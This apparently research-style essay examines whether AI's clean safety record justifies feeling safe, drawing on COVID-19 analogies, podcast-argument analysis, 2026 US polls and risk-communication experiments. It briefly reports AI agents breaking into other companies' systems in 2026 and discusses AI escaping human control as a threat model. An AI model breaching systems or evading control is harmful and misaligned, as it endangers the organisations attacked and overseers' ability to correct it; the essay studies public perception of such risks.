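Both essays are about how fast AI is advancing and how it will affect people's work. Neither mainly argues that AI will kill huge numbers of people or escape human control, so even if both are right, that doesn't show that a catastrophe is coming. Shumer comes closest to discussing the inference from past harmlessness when he describes people who tried ChatGPT in 2023, were unimpressed and stopped paying attention. He says they were right about the early versions but are judging today's AI by a product that no longer exists. A person who feels safe because the chatbots of 2023 were harmless makes a similar mistake.

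John Coogan, who co-hosts a technology talk show, replied in *AI Is Not Covid* on the day Shumer's essay appeared in Fortune. He accepts that AI is growing exponentially for now, but objects that infections followed a logistic curve. He expects AI to change society in a series of such curves, with bottlenecks and time to adjust. This objection does little to defend the people who were calm in February 2020, because the epidemic killed millions before it leveled off.

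Coogan's other objection is better. Almost anyone could catch the virus, so it made sense to warn everyone at once, but AI affects programmers long before surgeons, whose patients still want a human to operate. Events since then fit his view better than the image of a world transformed in three weeks. Unemployment in the United States stayed below 5 per cent for most of 2026. However, Shumer allowed up to five years, so it is too early to say his forecast has failed. Coogan's objection also applies only to jobs, since a biological weapon made with AI's help would endanger surgeons as much as programmers.

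Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, object that opening with a pandemic that killed millions is bound to frighten readers, and that frightened people press politicians to restrict a useful technology. They see AI as a tool that lets ordinary people build things, research an illness or start a business. They may be right that fear leads to bad policy, but the comparison could frighten readers and still be accurate.

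### How far the comparison holds

COVID-19 had already caused 170 known deaths by 30 January, so anyone who doubted the warnings that day had to explain why there would not be many more. AI has caused no catastrophes to count. People can measure how capable AI systems are, but capability is not the same as harm, so the comparison is much stronger for Schrittwieser's and Shumer's claims than for a warning of mass death.

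Scientists also knew roughly how a respiratory virus spreads and kills. Adalja could compare the new virus with a list of dangerous features because researchers had studied many others. Specialists have no agreed list for AI, and they dispute whether training would ever produce a system that worked against its makers. But Adalja and Lucey were right before scientists had established that people without symptoms could spread the virus. People can have good grounds for alarm while an important part of the mechanism is still uncertain, if they understand enough of the rest.

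The flu of 1918 killed so many people that governments still planned for another pandemic like it, even if few planners expected to live through one. Anne Schuchat, the CDC's second-in-command, recalled that in the back of her mind there was always a "Yeah, but I'm not going to have to go through it". Officials who dismissed COVID-19 were ignoring a kind of disaster that had already occurred. An AI catastrophe has no such precedent, so doubting that one will happen is easier to defend, but the lack of a precedent doesn't prove that people are safe.

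The virus spread much faster than AI has advanced so far. WHO announced a pandemic only ten weeks after the first report from Wuhan, and cases outside China were doubling more than twenty times as fast as METR's measure of AI's abilities has doubled recently. In *There’s Little Evidence for Today’s AI Alarmism*, published by the technology think tank ITIF, David Moschella made a related argument against the 2023 statement that ranked AI alongside pandemics. He wrote that pandemics start suddenly while the risks of AI build up over time, as those of climate change do, so governments can be patient. This is a fair objection to panic, but it assumes that the risks will be visible as they build up. COVID-19 struck some countries before others, so people in London and New York could watch hospitals fill up in Italy. If an AI system escaped human control, there might be no such early warning from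 another country.

People who warn about AI also have different interests from those who warned about COVID-19. An epidemiologist who predicted a pandemic might gain attention, but he would have to live through it and would look foolish if it never came. Shumer sells AI products and invests in AI companies. In his essay, he tells readers to pay for the best models, practise for an hour a day and follow him online for advice. This is a good reason to check his account of what AI can do. It is a poorer reason to distrust people who say that AI could kill everyone, since that claim seems unlikely to help sell it. Those who reassure us have interests too. Chilson is head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, Frazier also works with it, and both want laws that limit how far governments can restrict AI. AI companies are among the sponsors of Coogan's show. We should check the claims on both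 sides, because we can't judge whether they are true from the interests of the people who make them.

### An alarm that did not come true

Anyone who compares AI with COVID-19 has chosen a case in which the alarm proved right. Readers already know this, so the sceptics look foolish from the start. A writer who wanted to make sceptics look sensible could choose one of the scares that Boris Johnson remembered.

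In the 1990s, British scientists feared that people who had eaten infected beef would develop a human form of mad cow disease, which destroys the brain. Johnson recalls a government medical officer warning that Britain would need a hospice on every corner for the victims. The number of human cases stayed very small, but the livestock industry suffered damage that Johnson calls "colossal". Some of the measures that hurt farmers may also have protected people who ate beef, so the episode does not prove that the fear was baseless.

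An essay about AI that began "Think back to the mad cow scare" would incline readers to dismiss the danger before they had learned anything about AI. Shumer's opening inclines them to take the danger seriously, with no better justification. Both openings rely on a single example that the writer chose because of how it ended, as does the story about coffee that Scott Alexander criticised.

In early 2020, Johnson was thinking of the mad cow scare, while Adalja had a list of features that make viruses dangerous. Johnson could learn from the scare that officials sometimes exaggerate, but not whether the new virus would spread. Unlike the new virus, mad cow disease did not pass easily from person to person, and he could have found that out by comparing the diseases instead of the scares.

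## Whether beliefs about AI show the pattern

Psychology can explain why people might infer too much from a clean record, but that doesn't prove that many people do so about AI. To find out, we need to know how safe people feel and what reasons they give.

### The reasons podcast guests give

Koçak and colleagues, who compared Yann LeCun's reasoning with Roman Yampolskiy's, drew on nearly all of the first 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast, released between April 2018 and March 2026. Language models summarised what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI. Two models then separately split each summary into conclusions and their premises, and a third compared the two versions and produced a final one.

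The models also filled in premises that guests had left unsaid. For example, Marc Andreessen argued that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof, and the models added the premise that the claim that AI will destroy humanity is extraordinary.

They found 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. They then paired optimists with pessimists and looked for the premises each pair disagreed on, counting a disagreement as a root disagreement if it did not follow from another. Claims about past or present facts made up 39 per cent of the premises but only 19 per cent of the root disagreements. Claims about cause and effect accounted for 40 per cent of the root disagreements and forecasts for 26 per cent, both well above their share of the premises. So the two sides mostly accept the same record and disagree about what will happen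 next, which is where premise 3 matters.

Koçak and colleagues also had the models group the arguments by the mechanism they relied on. Ten speakers made the most common optimistic argument, that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term. Eight said the danger comes from people misusing AI, not from AI acting on its own. Five said AI lacks the drives that evolution gave humans, so it has no motive to threaten anyone.

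Only two speakers relied on the absence of precedent. They said that nobody can estimate the probability of AI doom, because a valid estimate requires earlier occurrences and a known mechanism. This is not quite the inference from past harmlessness, since someone who can't estimate the probability can't know that it is low.

Two other speakers came closer to the inference, arguing that humanity has nearly been destroyed many times and that surviving such threats makes a civilisation more resilient. But only survivors could have appeared on the podcast, so this argument is open to the same objection as the count of zero extinctions.

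Guests appealed to precedent much more often when they talked about jobs. Eight speakers argued that past technologies had created enough new work to replace what they destroyed. This is a better use of the record, because economists have many earlier waves of automation to study. The guests seem to have appealed to history mainly on questions where some of it was relevant, though AI may still affect jobs differently from past technologies.

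Six pessimists made an argument about complacency, which is worded in the catalogue as "the absence of past catastrophe breeds complacency", along with the claim that people do not viscerally grasp the danger. The same entry includes arguments that researchers censor themselves or deny the risk because it is unsettling, so some of the six may never have mentioned AI's past record. Those who did call other people complacent did not, by saying so, show that this was true.

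### What the podcast can't tell us

Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments. They found nothing invented and accepted 196 without reservation. But they worked from the models' summaries, so they could not have noticed anything the summaries left out of the interviews. They also did not check the later grouping by mechanism, which the counts above depend on.

The count of two could also be too low because people may rely on a clean record without saying so. Someone who calls AI doom an extraordinary claim, for example, may think so because nothing like it has ever happened, but the models would record only the word "extraordinary".

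More importantly, Fridman's guests are mostly scientists, founders and writers who have had to defend their views before. People who feel safe just because nothing has gone wrong are less likely to be invited to talk about AI for three hours. They also may not know why they feel safe, just as the students in the smoke-filled room seemed unaware of how much other people's calm had affected them. So the podcast is good evidence that prominent optimists rarely defend the inference from past harmlessness, but weak evidence about how often ordinary people make it.

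### How worried Americans are

Polls cover ordinary people, but they measure different things. Someone may be concerned about a catastrophe without thinking it likely, or think it likely without wanting the government to act.

In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked about people's concern over AI. Public First polled 2,064 adults for Politico from 13 to 15 September, asking how great the risk was and whether to pause AI development (reported in The Blaze's *Poll*, 2026). In October, the Associated Press and the research centre NORC asked what the government should prioritise (results in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026).

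| What the poll measured | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Concern | Whether future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |
| Estimated risk | Whether AI will destroy humanity | 17% almost certainly, 20% significant risk, 26% moderate risk |
| Priority | Whether the government should ensure that AI stays under human control | About 80% called this extremely or very important |
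| Support for action | Whether to pause AI development to reduce the risks | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% did not know |

Going by these answers, AI's clean record has not put the public at ease. Only 25 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents were unconcerned about human survival, and some of them presumably had reasons other than that record, such as believing that superintelligence is impossible. The 73 per cent who were concerned do not necessarily expect a catastrophe, though. Almost anything "could potentially" threaten human survival, and a person who puts the chance at 1 per cent may reasonably be very concerned about it.

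The Politico question comes closer to a probability. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, said in September that AI had a more than 10 per cent chance of wiping out humanity within a decade. About one American in six went further, answering "almost certainly". But one person may use "moderate risk" to mean 2 per cent and another to mean 40 per cent.

Asking whether a goal is important reveals little about priorities, because people can call every goal important. The respondents who wanted AI under human control were about as keen for the government to protect workers. Reuters and Ipsos asked 1,277 adults to choose between two goals for the United States. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 73 per cent said it was more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23 per cent chose staying ahead of the rest of the world. This is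 better evidence of a priority, but it does not show how people rank AI against other problems, such as the cost of living.

Support for action depended heavily on the options each poll offered. About half of Politico's respondents wanted a pause. Quinnipiac offered four choices, and 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55 per cent thought slowing down would be good and 13 per cent thought it would be bad. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

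### Before and after the summer of 2026

If people are reassured by a clean record, they should worry more when something goes wrong. The summer of 2026 is a rough test of this, because people learned in July and August that AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. In September, prominent people in the industry warned that AI could kill everyone.

The best evidence would be a question about catastrophe that a pollster asked in June and again in September. The repeated questions whose results have been published are less suitable.

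| Question | Earlier result | Result in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac: AI will do more harm than good in your day-to-day life | 55% (March 2026) | 53% |
| Reuters/Ipsos: AI is having a negative impact on society | 36% (August 2026) | 39% |
| YouGov: concerned about AI ending humanity, liberals | 42% (2023) | 61% |
| YouGov: concerned about AI ending humanity, conservatives | 45% (2023) | 44% |

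Only the Quinnipiac row compares figures from a few months before the incidents and after them, and the answers hardly changed. The March poll reached 1,397 adults by telephone and had a margin of error of 3.3 points, according to *Public anxiety surges as AI integration outpaces trust*, so a fall of 2 points is too small to show a change in opinion. But the question is about what people expect in their daily lives, which AI agents that hack companies may not affect. Someone could also become much more afraid of extinction without changing her answer.

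The Reuters/Ipsos figure was the highest since the pollsters began asking in March. The August poll came after the break-in at Hugging Face, so a comparison with it mostly measures the effect of what happened in September. If the August sample was about the same size, chance could easily produce a difference of 3 points. The warnings may still have had an effect, because a poll of this size is too small to detect a reaction as strong as homeowners' reaction to a flood. The number of flood insurance policies rose by about 9 per cent after a flood, and the same proportional rise would take 36 per cent of respondents to 39 per cent.

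YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* has the most relevant question, but its two polls are three years apart. Many things changed in that time, including the president, and Donald Trump's support for fast AI development may have made liberals more hostile to AI. So we can learn little about the effect of the incidents from the 19-point increase among liberals. The polls are more useful for testing whether AI's clean record reassures people. AI caused no catastrophe between 2023 and 2026, yet concern about it ending humanity rose sharply among liberals and stayed about the same among conservatives. If the lack of a catastrophe reassured people, something else must have worried them at least as much.

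In Quinnipiac's earlier polls, the share of Americans who expected more harm than good from AI similarly rose 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026, to 55 per cent, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). An Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March found that 42 per cent expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next decade and 17 per cent expected a positive one. So Americans had already become more negative about AI before the summer, during a period with no catastrophe and fewer alarming headlines.

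Comparing different polls is not a reliable way to fill the gaps, because pollsters find their respondents in different ways and a small change in wording can move the answers by several points. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 71 per cent of Americans told The Economist and YouGov in May that AI was developing too fast. In October, 64 per cent said so to the Associated Press and NORC. That drop could come from differences between the polls, so it doesn't show that the incidents calmed people down.

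### Dread and familiarity

High levels of worry about AI are consistent with Paul Slovic's 1987 article *Perception of Risk*, which reported that hazards seem greater when they are new and dreaded. A machine that escapes human control and kills everyone is both. On Slovic's theory, people should overrate this danger compared with, say, driving, rather than be complacent about it, even if AI has never harmed anyone.

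The overall level of worry fits Slovic's finding, but the trend fits it less well. If unfamiliarity makes AI frightening, people should worry less as they get used to it. But the March 2026 release of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* reported that Americans were using AI more while their views of it were becoming more negative. This is also evidence against the prediction that daily harmless use makes people feel safe, but it is weak because the new users may not be the people whose views became more negative.

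Another result from September fits poorly with a theory based on novelty. Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, and 52 per cent chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Autonomous agents are the less familiar threat, so we might have expected them to worry people more. People may have chosen misuse because they have heard that criminals already use AI, in which case their fears partly reflect AI's record. They may also have judged, sensibly, that malice is more certain in humans than in machines.

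The link between AI's past record and people's beliefs is clearer in research on smaller harms. For *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) described AI failures to 960 Americans. Participants were widely aware of faults that show up in a chatbot's answers, such as false statements, but many were unaware of problems in how companies build the system, such as how they collect data. Li and colleagues also cite a study by Tolsdorf and others in which people thought most chatbot risks were unlikely, except for misinformation and unhelpful answers, which are the failures an ordinary user is most likely to have seen.

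A person can dread AI in the abstract and still trust the chatbot on her phone. Slovic's work would explain the dread, and the research on experience would explain the trust. A poll about human survival will probably pick up her dread, but her trust may have more influence on whether she gives an AI agent access to her bank account.

### What people might still be getting wrong

A poll cannot show whether the public underestimates or overestimates the danger of AI, because nobody knows how great the danger is. Suppose the average American puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10 per cent. That estimate is far too high if the true chance is 1 per cent, and far too low if it is 40 per cent. Specialists defend figures across that range and beyond it.

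Americans may instead think that the danger is large but a long way off. The podcast offers some support for this, because the most common reason for optimism was that superintelligence is not near, and two other speakers said that a distant or uncertain date makes the risk less urgent. It is harder to tell whether the public thinks this, because the Politico question set no date. Suppose Ben thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe within 10 years, while Clara thinks there is the same chance within 100. If each assumes that the risk is the same every year, Ben's figure is about 2.2 per cent a year and Clara's is about 0.22 per cent. Both might tell a pollster that the risk is significant, but Ben has ten times as much reason to want something done this year. Exponential growth bias would push people towards Clara's view.

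A third possibility is that people worry but do little about it. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing jobs to AI. He also brought up the film *Terminator*, in which robots try to exterminate humanity, and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." If many people feel like this, their inaction comes from helplessness rather than a belief that AI is safe. Doing little can also be reasonable, since one person giving up chatbots will not make a catastrophe less likely.

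Worry about AI at least correlates with support for regulation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in a 2023 national survey, people who saw greater risks were more likely to favour slowing AI development and banning some systems. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86 per cent wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down. But people can agree with a pollster without giving anything up. Asking what they would give up for slower development, or whether the issue would change their vote, would provide better evidence.

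The lack of strict laws is not evidence that people trust AI's clean record, either. Trump opposes a slowdown because, he says, it would give China an advantage. A politician could expect AI to be very dangerous and still oppose a slowdown because he thinks AI would be more dangerous in Chinese hands.

So the pessimists' claim that the absence of catastrophe has made people complacent poorly describes how Americans answered pollsters in September 2026. It may have been truer when some of the guests said it, since the episodes go back to 2018. It may also still be true of people who decide how much freedom to give an AI agent. Those people judge a particular system that has worked well for them, and a national poll about human survival would not show how they make that judgment.

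Researchers could test for the inference without knowing how dangerous AI is. They could ask people when, if ever, they would have expected a dangerous AI to cause a catastrophe, and then ask whether the years since 2023 have made them feel safer about the future. Someone who would not have expected even a dangerous AI to cause a catastrophe before 2035 has learned almost nothing about the danger from the lack of one in 2026. If she says it reassures her a great deal, she is giving it too much weight.

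## Whether public communication can correct the error

Most Americans already tell pollsters they worry about AI, so a message that only makes people more worried may not change the inference from past harmlessness. A person can be afraid of AI because of a film and still think that four quiet years show what the next four will be like. To correct the error, a message has to change what people conclude from a clean record. Researchers have had some success correcting a related mistake, exponential growth bias, and several tried to do so in the first year of COVID-19.

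### Helping people to see growth

For *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast recruited Americans in the second half of March 2020 through MTurk, a website for small paid tasks. In their first study, they found that the bias was stronger among conservatives than liberals. Conservatives underestimated how fast the number of infections had risen, perhaps because they had listened to President Trump, who was playing down the virus. They did not simply believe that there were fewer infections, since they gave higher numbers than liberals for the first three of the five days.

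In the second study, some participants, chosen at random, read a short warning that many people wrongly imagine steady growth, when in fact American cases were doubling every three days. All participants then estimated the number of cases on each of the past seven days. The estimates of those who had read the warning curved upwards more than the others' did, though still less than the actual case counts. Those who had read it were also more supportive of social distancing. If the warning had no effect, a difference in support at least this large would occur about 2 per cent of the time.

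But the warning also told people that cases were doubling every three days, so someone who hadn't known this could give a better answer without reasoning any better. The third study avoids this problem because everyone learned both the current number of cases and the doubling time. Everyone then predicted the number of cases about two weeks later, but one group first made four intermediate predictions, three days apart. If the trend continued, cases would double five times in fifteen days, a 32-fold increase, and the intermediate predictions led people through the doublings one at a time. This group's final predictions were 173 per cent higher than the other group's, and its members were more supportive of distancing and a lockdown.

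A few sentences of help can therefore improve people's estimates, at least for a danger that is heavily covered in the news. The evidence that such help changes their support for precautions is weaker, because in both studies chance alone could produce a difference that large about one time in fifty. Lammers, Crusius and Gast also asked about support straight after the estimates and report no follow-up, so we don't know whether the help led anyone to stay at home more, or to reason better about growth a month later.

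Asking an easier question can also help. The experiment in which Swiss students guessed the size of an imaginary outbreak was part of a larger one with 459 students. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, Schonger and Sele report that they asked half of the students about time instead of cases. These students estimated how long the outbreak would take to reach a million infections, and how many days the country would gain by slowing it down. The table shows how many students underestimated the growth or the benefit of slowing it.

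| Question | Cases, from growth rates | Cases, from doubling times | Time, from growth rates | Time, from doubling times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster outbreak | 90% | 67% | 42% | 21% |
| Slower outbreak | 65% | 41% | 54% | 28% |
| Benefit of slowing the outbreak | 94% | 87% | 44% | 36% |

The questions about time are easier because the answers are small numbers. Going from 974 infections to a million takes about ten doublings. That is 30 days if each doubling takes three days and 80 days if each takes eight, so slowing the outbreak gains 50 days. A student who miscounts and stops at nine doublings is wrong by only three days in the faster outbreak, but the same mistake would halve her answer if she were estimating cases. The median answer among students who learned the doubling times was 50 days, which is correct. Among those who learned the growth rates, it was 60 days.

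Schonger and Sele did not ask whether the students supported any precautions, but their results are still useful for anyone who writes about AI. Suppose the length of task an AI system can do doubles every four months, and some measure would slow the doubling to every eight months. AI systems would then take four years instead of two to handle tasks 64 times as long. Most people can probably see the value of two extra years more easily than that of a lower growth rate.

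*Exponential Growth Bias in the Prediction of COVID-19 Spread and Economic Expectation* (Banerjee and Majumdar, 2020) reports a randomised experiment that compared four ways to correct this bias. One group predicted the number of cases in several short steps. Two groups received feedback on their earlier errors, one as numbers and the other as graphs. The last group saw a range of forecasts from a statistical model. Predicting in steps reduced the bias, and the other three corrections reduced it more. The corrections also made people less willing to put money into a risky asset and less optimistic about the economy.

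People don't learn the same thing from all four corrections. A participant who sees a forecast can copy it without understanding why the number is so high. Feedback is more promising, because people find out that their own intuition failed. For example, someone could predict how long a task the next AI model can complete, check the result, and then make a new prediction for the model after that. But people who predict that there will be no catastrophe can't find out they were wrong until one happens.

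Correcting growth estimates also addresses only part of premise 3, that the coming years will resemble the past ones. A person may accept that AI's abilities are growing fast and still expect more capable systems to be harmless. None of these experiments tested an argument about why ability matters to the risk.

### Whether understanding changes behaviour

Even a good grasp of growth may not make people more careful. In *Understanding Exponential Growth Amid Pandemic*, Podkul, DeLuca and colleagues (2020) surveyed 991 people in Chile, 1,500 in China, 775 in Italy and 3,614 in the United States in April and May 2020. They asked how long a flu would take to spread from one person to a whole city of a million if each infected person infected two more per day. They counted "three weeks" as correct. Only 13 per cent of Americans and 22 per cent of Italians chose it, and the most common answer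 outside Italy was two months.

In the first three countries, people also estimated how likely they were to wear a mask, avoid crowds, keep children at home and avoid hospitals if nobody made them. In Chile and Italy, those who chose three weeks expected to be no more careful than those who chose two months, and in China they expected to be slightly less careful. Fear predicted caution better in Italy and China. Italians who said they felt horrified by COVID-19 rated themselves 6 to 11 percentage points more likely to take each precaution. In China, fearful people rated themselves more likely to take three of the four, but in Chile fear made no clear difference.

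Podkul and colleagues conclude that health campaigns should appeal to emotion instead of explaining growth rates, which is a stronger conclusion than their evidence supports. In Chile, respondents already put their chance of wearing a mask at 92 per cent on average, which left little room for either knowledge or fear to raise it. The survey question is also a poor measure of who understands growth. If every infected person infects two more each day, the total triples daily and passes a million on the thirteenth day, so the best answer is two weeks. Three weeks is about right only if each person infects two others once and then stops. People who chose two weeks were no more careful than the rest in Chile, Italy or China, so counting two weeks as correct would not change the finding for those countries.

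The American results point the other way. Americans who chose three weeks were more likely to fear that the country would lift restrictions too quickly. In the researchers' model, a typical politically independent respondent who chose three weeks had a 90 per cent chance of holding this view, nearly 20 points more than one who chose a year. Worry about catching the virus also strongly predicted this fear. The American survey and Lammers, Crusius and Gast asked about policies, while the other three surveys asked about people's own habits, which may explain part of the disagreement between those three and Lammers, Crusius and Gast. People may use arithmetic to judge a lockdown but rely on their feelings, or on what their neighbours do, when deciding whether to wear a mask. For AI, support for policies probably matters more, since one person can do little about the risk by changing her habits.

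All of this evidence is correlational. Italians who lived near a bad outbreak had more reason both to be horrified and to stay at home, so their fear may not have caused their caution. To test whether frightening people makes them more cautious, researchers would have to frighten a randomly chosen group and compare its behavior with that of a group they hadn't frightened.

### Describing a risk over thirty years

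A danger with a 1 per cent chance of happening each year sounds remote. Over 30 years, the chance that it happens at least once is

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.26, or 26 per cent.

The same risk can be stated over a longer period, just as a growth rate can be stated as a doubling time. This could help people who round small risks down to zero. A driver with a one in 5 million chance of dying on each trip may not think a seat belt worth the trouble. But if she makes two trips a day for almost 70 years, she will make about 50,000 trips, and her chance of dying on one of them is about 1 per cent. Putting on the belt takes little effort, so a rule of always wearing it is easier to justify if she thinks about a lifetime of driving.

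The cost of protection has to cover the same period as the risk. Suppose a flood would do $200,000 of damage to a house, the chance of a flood is 1 per cent a year and insurance costs $2,700 a year. The owner can compare one year's premium with an average loss of $2,000, or 30 years of premiums, $81,000, with an average loss of $60,000. Either way, she would pay 35 per cent more than her expected damage. If an insurer advertised the 26 per cent chance of a flood over 30 years beside the price for a single year, the policy would look like a bargain.

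A communicator can also make nearly any risk look large by choosing a long enough period. A risk of 0.1 per cent a year comes to 3 per cent over 30 years and 63 per cent over 1,000. Thirty years is a natural choice for a homeowner with a 30-year mortgage, but AI has no equally obvious period. A fair message could give the risk for one year and for one or two longer periods, so that people can see how the figures are related.

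A further difficulty with AI is that the calculation for the house assumes a constant yearly risk, as people do when they infer too much from AI's past. If a risk starts at 1 per cent and doubles annually, the chance of disaster reaches 28 per cent after five years. Telling people that a constant yearly risk of 1 per cent amounts to 26 per cent over 30 years might alarm them about AI and still leave them with the wrong idea of why the past is a poor guide. There is also no agreed yearly figure for AI, so a precise-looking total would be based on a guess.

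### Frightening people about AI

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, want the public to demand rules for AI but advise campaigners not to talk about extinction. They give three psychological reasons. People reminded of death often become defensive and cling to their existing beliefs. Exponential growth bias makes stories of rapid AI progress feel unrealistic. People also engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives, which is a particular problem for a catastrophe that has never happened.

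The first of these reasons would be a serious obstacle to correcting the inference from past harmlessness. If a warning of extinction frightens people into looking for reassurance, they can easily find it in AI's clean record. However, people have sometimes responded to warnings of mass death. Trippenbach and colleagues mention the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which showed a nuclear war and influenced opinion even though no such war had occurred. They distinguish this case from AI because people in 1983 knew what had happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. The distinction is reasonable, and it implies that warnings about AI may have to explain the danger through something people already know.

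To test their advice, they showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages in October 2025, three on each of six themes. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst overall, though young adults ranked existential risk fourth of the six themes.

This shows which messages people prefer, not whether a message is true or improves anyone's reasoning. The method only ranks messages against one another, so even the last-ranked message could make people more concerned than they were before. Three messages are also a small sample of what someone could say about extinction. One badly received message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health, and the same could happen with any theme.

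The advice may also win support for regulation without correcting the error. A mother who learns that chatbots can harm teenagers might support strict laws on AI, which might even reduce the risk of catastrophe. But if asked whether AI could ever escape human control, she might still answer that it has never done so. Campaigners may not mind this, but it should concern anyone who wants the public to judge the risk well, because support based on today's harms could disappear once companies fix them.

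A frightening message also needs to give people something to do. A warning about house fires can tell people to buy a smoke alarm, which is cheap and plainly relevant. The truck driver who told the Associated Press that he could do nothing to control AI would gain little from being more afraid of it. He could contact a politician, or refuse to give an AI agent access to his bank account. Refusing access would protect his savings but would hardly affect the chance of a catastrophe, so a message that presented it as a solution would mislead him. Honest messages about AI are harder to write than messages about seat belts because most of the useful precautions are up to companies and governments.

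### A talk at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) describes one attempt to persuade people by argument. In March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for 13 minutes, discussed his case with the physicist Greg Kestin for 35 minutes, and then took questions. Kestin raised counterarguments, such as that language models might understand human values well because they learn from human writing.

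Before and after the event, audience members estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanently disempower humanity if companies carried on largely unimpeded. Of about 180 attendees, 89 answered both times. Their median answer rose from the 40 to 60 per cent range to the 60 to 80 per cent range, but this overstates the change because the ranges were so wide. The average rose by only about 6 points, from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer.

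| How much people had heard about the topic before | Number of people | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The people who knew least changed their views most, and their confidence in their answers also rose most, by 0.8 on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares see the rise in confidence as a sign that people had genuinely updated their beliefs. But people would also feel more confident after hearing a persuasive speaker who was wrong. Newcomers should change most whether the argument is good or bad, because they have the most to learn and the least knowledge with which to resist a bad argument. An identical event with an able sceptic of AI risk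 would help to separate these explanations. If newcomers became just as confident that AI was safe, their confidence would mostly reflect which speaker they had heard.

The evidence is weak in other ways. There was no control group, one of the two researchers was the speaker, and people who had just listened to him may have felt they ought to give a higher number. They answered again only at the end of the evening, so nobody knows what they thought a week later.

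Most importantly, AI's clean record had not reassured these people. Before Soares spoke, their median estimate was already around 50 per cent, compared with 5 per cent among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. The survey also did not ask people why they changed their estimates. Someone might have raised hers because she now saw why safe behaviour by weak systems proves little about strong ones, or because the speaker sounded worried.

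### Articles and headlines

Hou, Hao and colleagues tested written warnings on people who had not sought them out. Their experiment, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what readers think of it, and it mostly did not. One group, called the Doomsday condition, read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other severe harms from AI. The researchers analysed the answers of the 97 readers who passed a comprehension test.

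After reading the articles, these people had a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing. The data on society were about 147,000 times more probable if opinions had changed than if they had not, and the data on testing were about 37 times more probable. The results were inconclusive for the questions on losing control of AI, which were the closest to the catastrophe that the articles warned about. Perhaps the articles worsened people's general impression of AI without changing what they thought it might do. Alternatively, 97 people may have been too few to reveal a change, particularly because the questions about control differed before and after reading.

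Losing faith in safety testing might be a step towards better reasoning, if people have realised that a system with a clean test record can still be dangerous. But they might equally have become more pessimistic about everything to do with AI, including tests that work well. Hou and colleagues asked how far testing can prevent harm in general, so their results cannot show which happened.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three much larger experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others saw headlines about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none. The headlines about the threat to humanity raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about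 a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. On a ten-point scale the evidence was weaker, and the effect was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

These experiments had control groups, so they are better evidence of cause and effect than the Harvard survey. They also tested the common objection that warnings of catastrophe distract people from harms AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign of this. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms somewhat lower, but this did not recur in the third. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that such headlines could still draw money, expertise and regulators' attention away from present harms, even if ordinary readers keep caring about them.

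However, five headlines contain hardly any argument. People who rate AI as more dangerous after reading them have learned that newspapers write about the danger, which may be some evidence that it is real, but they have not learned why a clean record is weak evidence of safety. The experiments therefore show that a warning can raise concern slightly without improving people's reasoning.

Longer explanations may do more. In a pilot study by Wilson, 52 per cent of readers became moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks after reading a three-minute article, and 56 per cent became more supportive of federal regulation. But the study was small, Wilson wants to increase public concern about superintelligence, and readers could have become more concerned without following the argument.

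AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal survey of Americans that compared arguments for taking the risk seriously. The appeal to expert opinion did worst, although campaigners often rely on it. The arguments that most raised people's estimates of the risk were about ordinary human processes getting out of hand, for example because technology moves too fast. Perhaps people find it easier to extend a pattern they have already seen than to accept a completely new kind of danger.

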